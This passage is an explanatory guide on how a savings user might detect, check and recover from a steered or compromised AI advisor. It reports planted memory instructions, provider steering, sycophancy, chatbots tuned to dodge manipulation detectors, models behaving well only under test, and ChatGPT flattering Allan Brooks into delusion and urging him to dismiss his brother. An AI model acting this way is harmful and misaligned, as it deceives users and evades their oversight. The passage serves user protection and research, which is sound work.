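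The result is very sensitive to L, which is the loss, not the amount she is moving. An overpriced index fund like the one in the fund experiment would cost her about £880. A check on that is worth 1% × £880 × 0.5, or £4.40, and the hour of advice would make sense only if the chance of deception were above 34%. The rule therefore supports paying to rule out a catastrophe but not mild steering. For mild steering she needs a check that costs almost nothing, such as comparing the fees of two funds on their own websites.

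The rule is too lax for two reasons. First, it ignores honest mistakes, which even a loyal advisor makes and the independent adviser may also catch. If there were a 5% chance of an honest mistake costing £2,000, and the adviser caught half of such mistakes, that would add £50 to the value of the hour. Second, the rule treats losing £40,000 as 40,000 times as bad as losing £1. It is much worse than that for someone who retires in six years. For the same reason, people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

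If she is very suspicious of the advice, she shouldn't pay for a check either. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses a similar choice about the output of reasoning models. A fallible test that uses few resources comes first, and a reliable one that uses more is available. The policy with the lowest cost has two thresholds. Suppose that good advice would earn the savings user an extra £600 in interest, and that the £150 check never fails. If the chance that the advice is sound is above about 99.6%, she does best to follow it unchecked. If that chance is below 25%, she should ignore the advice, because her expected gain is less than the fee. Between those figures, she should pay for the check.

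### How well the theory fits an AI

Unlike Sobel's enemy, most of the compromised advisors that researchers have documented don't plan ahead. An assistant whose memory contains a planted note about a financial blog will favour the blog on a £50 question as readily as on a £40,000 one. A sycophantic advisor flatters its user about her poems before it flatters her about a restaurant investment. Answers to small questions are therefore evidence about these advisors, with a likelihood ratio other than 1. Suppose a loyal advisor goes along with a mistaken claim 10% of the time and a sycophantic one 50% of the time. Each time the user's advisor agrees with something she knows to be false, the odds of sycophancy rise fivefold, so three such cases in a row would raise them from 1:99 to 125:99.

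This makes small questions more useful than Sobel's model implies, but only for detecting faults that appear everywhere. A planted instruction can be limited to one subject. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated approval, and it singled out the gullible 2% of users, so most users would have seen a clean record. A model that behaves well only when it seems to be under test would be closer to the enemy in Sobel's model.

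A provider does plan ahead, but its calculation differs from that of an enemy with one client. If a bank's chatbot steered a million customers with £40,000 each into a fund that cost each of them £880, together they would lose £880 million. An amount too small for any one customer to check can therefore add up to a very large sum for the company. But the company's reputation is shared across its customers too, so it could lose the trust of all million at once if one instruction leaked. This probably restrains large providers more than a small firm that sells through somebody else's assistant. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models a related trade-off, in which an AI agent earns a reward whenever someone delegates to it and must weigh that reward against its future reputation.

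*Le Bureau des Légendes* models double agents who serve two rival intelligence agencies, much as a steered advisor serves both its user and whoever steers it. In the model, the arrangement lasts only while both agencies' beliefs stay within a certain range, and it always collapses eventually. Customers monitor their chatbots much less closely than spy agencies monitor their agents, so a steered advisor's arrangement could take a long time to collapse.

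#### A chance nobody knows

The 1% in the savings example is invented. No one has measured c for a deployed advisor, and plausible guesses could differ by a factor of a hundred. At 0.1% the check is worth £20, and at 10% it is worth £2,000. Under the rule, she should skip the check only if she believes the chance is below 0.75%, and her advisor's record on small questions gives her little reason to believe that.

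She would do better to guess too high than too low. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model of how long workers should spend checking AI drafts, gives the cost of a wrong estimate as proportional to

m − 1 − ln m

where m is the true error rate divided by the worker's estimate of it. Someone who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are (m = 10) pays a penalty of about 6.7. Someone who thinks they are ten times more common than they are (m = 0.1) pays about 1.4. The model concerns ordinary errors and lets workers vary how long they check, so these numbers don't transfer directly to a hostile advisor. The asymmetry probably does, because too much checking wastes a few hours while too little can lose the savings.

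An advisor's loyalty can also change quickly. The GPT-4o update reached users within two days, and one click can plant a memory. Even a perfect check in January only shows whether the advisor was loyal in January. Suppose a loyal advisor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of becoming compromised. The chance that it has been compromised reaches 0.75% after about 75 days and 3.6% after a year. On these figures, a £40,000 decision needs a new check if the last one is more than about 75 days old.

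#### An advisor that controls the evidence

The advisor can influence d, the chance that a check catches bad advice. If the savings user asks it to find her an independent adviser, or lets it write the summary she takes to the meeting, d might fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The check is then worth 1% × £40,000 × 0.1 = £40, less than the £150 it costs, so under the rule she should skip it. Following the rule literally would mean checking least when the advisor controls most of what she sees, so she should instead spend the £150 on a check that the advisor can't influence.

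Even an honest advisor can lower d. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) works through a treatment decision with three possible conditions. Treatment helps a little in the first (30% likely), does harm in the second (60%) and helps a lot in the third (10%). Without AI, the decision-maker does her own research, and her decisions are worth 0.364 on the paper's scale, minus 0.244 for the effort. An AI then tells her, correctly, whether she has the third condition. If she doesn't, further research is no longer worth the effort, so she stops and goes untreated, although she may have the first condition. Her decisions are now worth 0.30, a fall of 17.6%. She is still better off overall because she has saved the effort, but she has stopped collecting the information that would let her notice if the AI were wrong.

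A strategic advisor could also exploit the rule. If it knew she pays for a check on anything above £30,000, it could suggest moving £20,000 now and £20,000 in the spring. A check on each half would be worth only £100, so she would check neither. She can avoid this by adding up related decisions before applying the rule.

#### Checking everything

A user could respond to these doubts by checking every answer, but that would defeat much of the purpose of having an advisor. Checking 500 answers a year for five minutes each takes about 42 hours. *Alignment Debt* (2025) treats such work as a real burden of using AI, in time and attention, and notes that researchers have rarely studied how it adds up in everyday use. People also run out of energy for checking. *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of how people handle AI-generated content, gives each simulated user a limited amount of effort and a choice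 between accepting, verifying and discarding each item. It sets the stakes at 0.95 for medicine, 0.85 for finance and 0.20 for simple explanations of everyday topics. With the stakes at zero, the simulated user accepts everything, which is about right for minor questions such as recipes.

Users should still check some small answers. *Counting the Bandages* points out that a worker can stop checking once errors are rare enough, but can only learn how rare they are from drafts that somebody has audited. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) adds that as an agent's errors become rarer, occasional checks matter less for catching errors and more for keeping the user's trust at the right level. For the savings user, a few random checks on small questions would take perhaps an hour or two a year. They would expose a planted memory or a habit of flattery, but not an advisor that behaves well until a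 major decision comes up, so most of her checking should go to the few decisions where a mistake would do serious harm.

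## How users could notice

The woman with £40,000 in savings will notice if her advisor gets her retirement date wrong, describes a button that isn't on her bank's website or suddenly changes its tone. She may notice a payment she didn't ask for if she reads her statements. She can't see the provider's standing instructions to the advisor, how a search tool ranked the funds, which funds it left out, or what the advisor told other customers who asked the same question. Steering works mostly through what she can't see, which is why fewer than one in ten people could identify the sponsored books when a chatbot hid its sales instructions.

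### What people notice

In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people each did three everyday or professional tasks with AI agents that the researchers had secretly compromised, for instance through a hidden note in a CV or a malicious email. The researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual, counting both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Among people who had seen only a general notice at the start, 8.6% noticed something and 2.7% could describe what was wrong.

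Before the tasks, 75.9% of participants said that they often checked AI outputs, but people who felt confident about spotting problems did no better than people who didn't. Participants commonly checked the first few outputs and accepted the rest. A student explained, "I only checked the first few things if they matched." An advisor that behaved well until a large decision came up would pass that check.

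People who judged an agent's output inconsistent with what they expected noticed attacks 24.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% for everyone else. The comparison is partly circular, because spotting an inconsistency is a large part of noticing an attack. Still, it suggests that having an expectation helps users notice attacks, and users who ask for advice before forming a view have no expectation to compare it with.

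Users may distrust an AI advisor without realizing that someone has tampered with it. In the cybersecurity experiment by Lit and colleagues, people distrusted the chatbot in 17 of 28 ratings when it was giving bad advice and in 8 of 42 when it wasn't. Yet nobody reported suspecting that the researchers had tampered with it, and some people followed advice they said they distrusted because they didn't know what else to do. Trust also fell when the chatbot made mistakes about the screen, such as where to find a button, but people rarely questioned its subtler mistakes about security. An advisor that recommended a bad fund would therefore probably seem reliable if its instructions for moving the money were correct.

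### Seven checks

Users can test the advisor deliberately instead of relying on a vague feeling. The table shows roughly which causes of bad advice each check can reveal.

| Check | Planted memory | False web sources | Provider's steering | Fault from training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions with known answers | If they touch the planted subject | If she knows the true source | If they touch the promoted product | Yes, if the fault is general |
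| Comparing outcomes with predictions | Slowly | Quickly, if a shop never delivers | Slowly | Slowly |
| Fresh session without memory | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Reading stored memories | Yes | No | No | No |
| Asking for reasons and sources | Partly | If she opens them | Rarely | Partly |
| Second advisor from another provider | Yes | Often not | Usually | Often not |
| Human with no stake | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

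The savings user can look up the fees of two funds on the funds' websites and then ask her advisor to compare them. A wrong fee may be an honest mistake, but correct fees followed by warm praise for the more expensive fund would be a stronger sign of steering. She can test for flattery by stating something she knows is false and seeing whether the advisor agrees. These questions should sound like her usual ones, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. The main weakness of these tests is that they only work on subjects she knows, and she mostly needs advice about others.

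To compare outcomes with predictions, a user has to write the predictions down somewhere the advisor can't edit. "The total fee in the first year will be £60" and "the transfer will arrive by Friday" are good predictions because one document or bank statement will settle them. "This fund will do well" is too vague to check. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to resist an always-wrong advisor only if they saw the correct answers. Investment returns give much poorer feedback than fees and dates.

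The best quick test for a note planted in an advisor's memory is to ask the same question in a fresh session without memory. If the advisor recommends a particular blog's fund in a user's usual chat but never mentions it in a temporary one, she should look at what it has saved. She needs to repeat the true facts in the temporary chat, such as her dislike of risk and her retirement in six years, or the answers may differ for good reasons. She should also ask more than once in each session, because a model's answers vary anyway. A fresh session may also reduce flattery, since models agree with a user more when they have her profile. But the comparison won't reveal problems that come from the provider's instructions, the model's training or the web pages it searches, because these are the same in both sessions.

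An even simpler check is for the user to read the assistant's stored memories. Some are facts about her, such as "retires in six years." Others are instructions to the assistant, such as to treat a site as a trusted source, and she should delete any of these she doesn't remember asking for. She should read the list on the settings page rather than ask for it in the chat, because the chat answer comes from the system she is checking. The list may be incomplete, since some assistants also draw on past conversations.

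The most natural check is to ask the advisor for its reasons, but this can backfire. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the advisor had standing instructions to "respond directly to your partner's questions and concerns" and to build rapport, so each objection gave it another chance to persuade. Lit and colleagues trained their bad chatbot to give false justifications, such as that modern practice no longer requires long passwords. One participant distrusted its password advice because it came without a good reason, which suggests that a more convincing false reason might have persuaded him.

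Sources are more useful, provided the user opens them. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem alone. A link to the fund's fee table makes checking that easy, but a link to a 90-page prospectus does not. She could also ask which funds the advisor didn't recommend and why, then compare its list with one from an independent comparison site, which might expose an omission she couldn't find by rereading the original answer. Asking "is anyone paying you to recommend this?" takes a few seconds, and an admission would be very informative. She would learn little from a denial, since a compromised advisor could give one too.

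#### A second advisor

Many people already ask one chatbot about another's answer. *Credible, Not Always Correct* studied how Reddit users verify legal advice from AI, and some described making ChatGPT and Gemini "argue with each other" to find errors. This can work, as it did for Allan Brooks, a Canadian whom ChatGPT had persuaded that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. A second chatbot helped him realize that he had not made one.

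How well it works depends on why the first advisor is wrong. A note planted in ChatGPT's memory doesn't affect Gemini, and neither does a bank's instruction to its own chatbot. Agreement between models is much weaker evidence against an ordinary mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that on 568 forecasting questions the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging them multiplies the typical error by

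√((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

Averaging three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 reduces the typical error by only about 8%, whereas averaging three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 would reduce it by about 32%.

Models can also be confidently wrong together. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 hard science questions, and all of them got six wrong. Each model gave the shared wrong answers consistently. The sample is too small to estimate how often this happens, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency on larger sets of questions, and more strongly among more accurate models. In one case, models from Google and the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information links them. Two products with different names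 may therefore be less independent than they look. A bank's chatbot may even run on the same model as the assistant the customer uses to check it.

Fake shops and customer-service numbers can mislead two AI advisors, because both may search the same web. Checking a phone number against a paper statement or bank card is therefore safer than asking a second advisor.

A user will get more from a second advisor if she asks it a neutral question before showing it the first advisor's answer. Models tend to defer to an answer someone has already stated, so if she pastes in the recommendation and asks whether it is sensible, the reply will partly reflect how agreeable the second model is.

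#### Someone with nothing to sell

Someone who earns nothing from the user's decision can, in principle, catch every cause of bad advice in the table. In *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), about 30 posts (19.6%) were by people who had asked an AI a legal question and then took its answer to Reddit for criticism. Forum advice is free and comes from people with many different backgrounds, but nobody checks their qualifications, and some of them may paste the question into a chatbot. A financial adviser who charges a fee and takes no commission is more reliable, and worth paying for when the possible loss is large.

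She should choose this person without the advisor's help. Her brother is a decent choice for a first look even if he knows little about funds, because he knows her and might ask why she is suddenly in a hurry.

### How many checks it takes

Suppose a compromised advisor steers its user on a share f of questions, and one check catches the steering with probability d when it is there. A random check then succeeds with probability f × d, and the chance that at least one of n checks succeeds is

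1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ

If the advisor steers on 5% of questions and a check catches half of those cases, a user who checks 20 random questions has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.975²⁰) of catching it at least once. The advisor may steer more often on high-stakes questions, where there is money to gain. If it steers on half of them, five checks on high-stakes questions give the user about a 76% chance (1 − 0.75⁵). She would need about 57 random checks to do as well.

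The formula assumes that checks succeed or fail independently, which is optimistic. Suppose a check always catches half of the possible kinds of steering, such as false fees, and never catches the other half, such as omitted funds. If her advisor uses only one kind and she doesn't know which, d is still 0.5 on average. But five high-stakes checks would find the steering only about 48% of the time, and even 500 would not get above 50%. Using five different kinds of check is therefore better than repeating the same one five times.

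She also needs to avoid mistaking an honest advisor's errors for disloyalty. If a loyal advisor gets 5% of answers wrong, 20 checks have a 64% chance of finding at least one wrong answer. One failed check is a reason to look more closely, but if several failed and all favoured the same seller, she would have reason to stop asking this advisor about money.

### Warnings during the conversation

Few people will run seven checks, so researchers have built tools that watch the conversation and warn the user while it is happening.

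#### DISARM

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested such a tool with 488 Americans. Each person rated how true a set of statements was, from 0 to 100, and picked a related question to discuss with an AI. The AI ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had a harmful hidden objective. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. The AI could use 17 manipulation tactics, at most one per reply, and eased off when the person resisted.

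After the AI's third reply, the 238 people in the DISARM group saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, small tags under its replies showed the kind of pressure it was using (emotional, cognitive or social). Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, explained how it might work on the reader and identified the hidden incentive behind it. A summary styled like a nutrition label showed how much of the conversation had contained such tactics. An earlier version had a detailed panel beside the chat, but people in a pilot study found it overwhelming and mostly ignored it.

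People's ratings moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief without the tool and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was about 8 to 16 points. People with the tool also rated the AI's intentions lower, at 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0, but their intention to follow its advice fell by less than their opinion of it did. The conversation made both groups about 11 points more confident in their beliefs, whether or not they knew it was manipulative.

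Smith and colleagues also labelled the 1,927 messages that people in the DISARM group wrote, and identified 16 kinds of response, two of which involved no resistance. A message could have more than one label.

| Type of response | Share of messages | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Going along | 40.5% | Continued normally (38.8%); gave a short, passive reply (10.1%) |
| Arguing with the content | 28.4% | Attacked the reasoning (12.7%); said the advice didn't fit their situation or values (12.0%); gave a counter-example (3.9%); demanded sources or proof (1.1%) |
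| Redirecting the AI | 24.0% | Asked for something more specific (11.8%); refused a suggestion (6.6%); asked for other perspectives (5.5%); told it to drop a line of argument (1.0%) |
| Showing a feeling | 7.0% | Expressed disbelief (5.4%), discomfort (1.0%) or hostility (0.7%) |
| Confronting its motives | 4.6% | Pointed out a pattern of steering (3.2%); asked whether it was manipulating them (1.1%); ordered it to stop (0.4%) |

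Even with a label under the reply, people argued about what the AI had said six times as often as they questioned why it had said it. The more often people went along with the AI, the further they tended to move towards the harmful belief (a correlation of 0.28), while those who argued or showed their feelings moved less. This doesn't prove that arguing protects anyone, because people who are hard to persuade probably argue more. Demands for proof were so rare that the study can't show whether they help.

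The 78% is probably close to the best that a warning could do, because DISARM displayed the tactic and incentive that the AI had to choose before writing each reply. A bank that was steering its customers would not disclose this. When the researchers tried to detect manipulation from the text alone, two people labelling the same 100 replies agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels matched theirs only slightly better than chance. People who have read that a chatbot may be manipulating them may also be reluctant to report that it changed their minds, which would exaggerate the warning's measured effect.

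#### AI Watchdog

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a tool in which a separate language model reads each exchange and looks for five patterns: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human feelings or memories, slipping in topics nobody asked about, and harmful advice. The tool has no inside information about the advisor. When the model detects one of these patterns, an animated dog beside the chat barks and the user sees a question that prompts her to think again.

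The experiment had 150 participants in five groups of 30. Each participant used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. Of the 28 replies each participant received, the researchers had scripted 10 to be manipulative. After each of those 10, participants could choose whether to follow the chatbot's suggestion. They could also flag any reply that seemed manipulative.

| Group | Followed the manipulative suggestion | Flagged manipulative replies |
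| --- | --- | --- |
| No tool | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing before the tasks | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the live warning that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference, a drop of 18 percentage points. In the trip task, the chatbot praised a hotel that was more expensive and had lower ratings than the alternative. Half of the people without the tool chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissible warning. The researchers had expected that requiring a written reply would strengthen the warning, but it didn't, perhaps because writing took attention that people needed for the decision. However, the two kinds of live warning did not differ significantly, and with 30 people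 in each group, the briefings might also prove effective in a larger study.

Four in five participants flagged nothing. The helpful warning helped people resist the steering, but they did not report more manipulation afterwards. Users may therefore not need to become experts in manipulation, but a tool's makers can't measure protection by asking people what they noticed. People followed flattering suggestions 77% of the time but followed steering towards the favoured brand only 29% of the time, possibly because the brand choices set two named options side by side. The savings user could set up a similar comparison by asking for two named funds and looking both up.

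Li and colleagues also found that interruptions worked better than quieter warnings. People noticed something wrong in 25% of cases when an alert stopped them, 20% when a small reminder accompanied every reply, and 8.6% with the notice at the start. These figures are approximate because the paper gives inconsistent group sizes. Interruptions helped most when checking was easy. The alert raised the rate from 9.8% to 50% in a web-search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task.

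### When the warning is the problem

In the group with the dismissable warning, AI Watchdog missed about 1.3 of the 10 manipulative replies and raised about four alerts on the other 18 replies. Human reviewers of a sample found manipulation in only 2% of the replies scripted as neutral, so most of the alerts on those 18 were false. About two alerts in three were still correct, because the researchers had made manipulation so common. If only 5% of replies were manipulative, about one alert in six would be correct at the same error rates, and users would soon learn to dismiss the warnings.

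The monitor could also be compromised. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that a monitor that changes people's decisions without making them more aware is a second layer of persuasion, and whoever controls it could use it to steer them. It would also process every conversation, which could reveal which users are easiest to influence. They therefore want independent audits of the monitor and a version that runs on the user's own device, though their prototype sent the text to a server. A warning model would protect users less than it seems to if it had the same maker or the same weaknesses as the advisor.

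In Li and colleagues' experiment, people who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, which they took as evidence of a careful system. Smith and colleagues worry that a tool that helps people resist a manipulative chatbot could similarly encourage them to keep talking to it. They suggest that the safest response may be to start a new conversation, switch to another AI, ask a non-AI source or stop altogether.

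Warnings might make people distrust all AI, including honest advisors, but the evidence on this is fairly reassuring. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) briefly warned people that language models can have motives, may follow instructions to persuade and may present one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings reduced a persuasive AI's effect on political views by about 48%. General trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which could be due to chance. Also telling people which way the AI would argue made no significant difference.

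Smith and colleagues found that trust in AI in general fell in both groups, but they measured it after telling everyone that the AI had manipulated them. Only the belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind fell significantly further among people who had used DISARM. Neither study tested whether warned people also reject good advice from a loyal advisor. AI Watchdog's results have the same gap, because they include how often people followed manipulative suggestions but not how often people followed sound ones.

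The experiments on live warnings also used tactics the researchers already knew. DISARM's AI picked its tactics from a fixed list, and AI Watchdog's model had definitions of the five patterns it looked for. A company that wanted to steer its customers could test its chatbot against such a detector and adjust the wording until the alerts stopped. A detector that reads only the conversation will also struggle to spot a fund the advisor left out.

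### What outsiders can detect

Some steering is invisible in one conversation but obvious across hundreds. An auditor can ask a bank's chatbot the same question many times and count how often it recommends the bank's own fund, then do the same with the underlying model rented directly from its developer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about

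7.84 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

conversations with each version, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that end in the recommendation. If the share rose from 20% to 25%, this would take about 1,090 conversations with each. For a gap as large as the one between the search page and the persuading chatbot in the e-book experiment (22.4% and 61.2%), 22 would do. A customer who asks once could never detect either.

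Auditors can compare companies too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite DarkBench, a set of test prompts that elicited manipulative patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models. The prompts are designed to provoke such behaviour, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use. But auditors can reuse the prompts to check whether a new version is worse than the last.

An audit can easily miss personal steering, because the auditor's account has no three-year history and no record of worries about retirement. Auditors can partly solve this by inventing users with different profiles, including lonely or gullible ones. But a company that recognised the auditors' accounts could stop steering them during the audit.

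When a company publishes its assistant's standing instructions, journalists and programmers can compare each version with the previous one and spot a line that favours a product or protects an owner. This works only if the assistant is using the published text, which outsiders can test only imperfectly, by getting the model to repeat its instructions. The published text also doesn't show steering that comes from fine-tuning, the ranking of search results or extra instructions added by a reseller. The savings user should therefore look for the bank's instructions as well as the developer's.

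People can only report problems they notice. Incident reports worked against GPT-4o's obvious flattery but would probably miss an advisor recommending a slightly overpriced fund. Reports are more useful when they include the date, the model's name, and the exact question and answer, preferably from several attempts. If these details are missing, the company can reply that it couldn't reproduce the problem, as OpenAI did with the fake customer-service numbers.

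## Recovering after the advisor is found out

Suppose the woman with £40,000 in savings opens her advisor's stored memories and finds an instruction she never wrote, telling it to rely on a certain financial blog. Two months ago she put £15,000 into a fund the blog promotes, and the advisor is due to transfer the other £25,000 on Friday. She has to stop the transfer, find the cause, repair or replace the advisor, review the decisions she made on its advice, and get used to judging for herself again.

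### Stopping the harm

She can act before she knows what went wrong, because a false alarm costs very little. If the fund would earn her an extra 1.5% a year, delaying the £25,000 transfer for a week costs her about £7. If the fund is a fraud, the delay saves her the full £25,000, so waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud is above about one in 3,500.

She should cancel the transfer and withdraw the advisor's access in her bank's own app, or by calling the number on her card. She should not rely on the advisor to disconnect itself, because it may falsely report that it has. She should also disconnect it from her email. Until then, she should speak to her bank and her brother by phone, since the advisor can read or hide their emails.

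Before deleting anything, she should export her conversations and photograph the list of memories. The bank or a regulator may want them, and she will need them to work out which decisions the blog influenced.

Since October 2024, British banks have usually had to refund up to £85,000 to customers whom a fraudster tricked into sending a payment, if the customers claim within 13 months. An overpriced but lawful fund would not count as fraud. It is less clear how the rule applies when an AI agent made the payment for the customer.

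### Repairing or replacing the advisor

Asking the same question in a fresh session without memory helps show whether a stored note caused the problem. Clearing the memory works only if the cause is a planted note, and other causes need different repairs.

| Cause | What repairs it | What doesn't | Decisions to review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted memory | Deleting the note and anything that could restore it | A new conversation with memory still on | Those on the planted subject since the note appeared |
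| Provider's steering | Moving to a provider with nothing to sell on that subject | Clearing memory, or asking for impartial advice | Those on anything the provider or its partners sell |
| Fault in the model | A different model, or a corrected version | Another app that runs on the same model | Those where she wanted a particular answer |

Microsoft suggests that users who have clicked questionable links consider resetting the assistant's whole memory to remove any planted notes. This is safer than deleting single entries, because a planted note can look like an ordinary fact. The user would lose the true notes too, but she can retype the few that matter in minutes. She should also delete the conversation in which the note arrived, in case the assistant draws on that too.

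Microsoft also gives companies ready-made searches for links that open an AI assistant and contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". One shows which employees clicked such a link. The savings user has no security team, but she can search her browser history for the same words, which would also show when she clicked.

If the provider is steering her, she can't fix that by changing a setting and has to stop using the service, at least for questions about money. If the model is at fault, only its developer can correct it, as OpenAI did when it rolled back the flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI retired GPT-4o itself in February 2026, according to Legal Reader's *California Man Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Encouraged Him to Attempt Suicide*.

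Some people don't want a replacement. Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, describes a Reddit group for people with AI partners. Its members held virtual funerals before OpenAI moved them from GPT-4o to the less flattering GPT-5. Someone that attached to an advisor may put off leaving even when they know it is unreliable.

### Why the beliefs remain

Deleting the note does not change what the savings user already believes, for example that the fund is low-risk. People go on relying on a claim after they have seen a credible correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect.

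*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes the standard experiment, in which participants read in a news report that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire. Some later read that this was wrong. When researchers ask what could have caused the explosions, people who saw the correction typically still mention the liquids, although they remember the details of the report. They usually rely on the claim less than people who saw no correction, but often more than people who never saw the claim.

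*The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* summarises one account of memory in which a correction does not overwrite the original claim. Both stay in memory, and a question can bring both to mind, where they compete. A correction may also leave events unexplained. For example, if a report blames explosions on flammable liquids and a correction says there were none, nothing explains the explosions, and the old answer is still available.

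Researchers measure these effects in standard deviations, written d. *Reply to* (Chan and Albarracin, 2025) reports an average correction effect of d = 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50) for false claims about science. If beliefs follow a bell curve, about 65% of people who saw a correction would believe the claim less than the average person who didn't. A 2017 analysis, which covered misinformation more broadly, found d = 1.14 to 1.33, which on the same assumption raises that share to about 87% to 91%.

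Estimates of how much belief remains differ even more. In the 2017 analysis, people who had seen both the claim and its correction were still 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations away from people who had seen neither. But *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 people and found a remaining effect of only r = −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation.

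Researchers also dispute whether corrections work at all, though the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. In 2023 Chan and Albarracin combined how much belief corrections removed and how much remained into a single score of 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. Butler and co-authors objected that this mixed two different effects and led others to conclude that corrections of science misinformation do little. Chan and Albarracin reply that a score of zero would mean corrections remove about as much belief as they leave, and that they never claimed corrections had no effect.

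The savings user's beliefs may be harder to shift than the average suggests. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, and when time had passed before the correction. All three conditions are normal with a personal advisor. The 2017 analysis also found that false beliefs were more persistent when people had thought of their own reasons for them, as she may have done when she told her brother about the fund. On the other hand, she may have more reason to accept a correction than the readers of the warehouse story, because she has £15,000 at stake and they had nothing.

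Losing trust in the advisor is not enough to undo the beliefs it encouraged. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 1,223 people read a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favour of cutting taxes for the rich. Explaining beforehand why AI text can be biased or false lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. Correcting the article's content reduced that influence, but only the explanation and correction together removed it entirely. The disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no detectable effect.

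The experiments used one article and tested people about a minute later, but studies of fake videos had similar results. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* found that a fake confession made people more likely to think the speaker was guilty, even when they said they believed the warning that it was fake. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* found that undermining the witness's credibility did not make such a warning more effective.

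### Going back over decisions

The savings user therefore has to correct individual claims as well as give up the advisor. She could list what she believes about the fund, such as that it is cheap, safe and easy to leave, and check each item against the fund's own documents. She should also write down why she came to believe these claims, because a correction alone would leave that unexplained. In her case, a blog's owner planted a note, and the advisor repeated the blog's claims.

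She should start with decisions that have a deadline, since some financial products have a cancellation period, often 14 or 30 days. After that, she can ask whether she would buy the fund today if she had the £15,000 in cash. If it charges 1.5% a year and an equivalent charges 0.2%, staying costs her £195 more a year, or about £1,170 by the time she retires, before any growth. An exit charge could cancel out that saving, so selling in anger could also be a mistake.

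The user doesn't have to reverse every decision she made with the advisor's help. A note about a financial blog probably didn't affect the advice on her boiler, but a flattering model may have affected every subject on which she hoped for a particular answer. She can't undo some decisions, such as sending a message that ended a friendship, and may not want to undo others. Few readers gave up their sponsored book after researchers explained the steering, and some Claude users kept believing that their relatives were stalking them.

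### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, the Canadian whom ChatGPT had convinced that he had made a mathematical breakthrough, gave The New York Times his whole conversation history. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* reprints the newspaper's investigation. Brooks was a 47-year-old recruiter and divorced father of three who had not finished high school. For a couple of years he had asked ChatGPT for recipes and for advice during his divorce, and he once asked whether shepherd's pie would kill his dog. "I always felt like it was right," he said.

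On 6 May 2025 he asked ChatGPT to explain pi after watching a video with his eight-year-old son. When he remarked that mathematics seemed a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, it called this "incredibly insightful". By midnight he was asking whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy". Over the next three weeks he spent about 300 hours on the conversation and asked for a reality check more than 50 times. He wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

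ChatGPT, which Brooks named Lawrence, called the theory chronoarithmics. It told him that their method had broken the encryption that protects payments, and urged him to warn the authorities. He wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and dozens of researchers. Only one person replied, and ChatGPT said the others were silent because his findings were so serious. It also said that a security agency was probably watching him, and he began checking the street through his curtains.

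Brooks did consult other people. Milton reports that the friends Brooks sent screenshots to were enthusiastic, which encouraged him. His brother thought he was manic, but ChatGPT gave Brooks reasons to discount that and told him, "You don't need him to believe you." Brooks's work suffered, he skipped meals and he smoked more cannabis.

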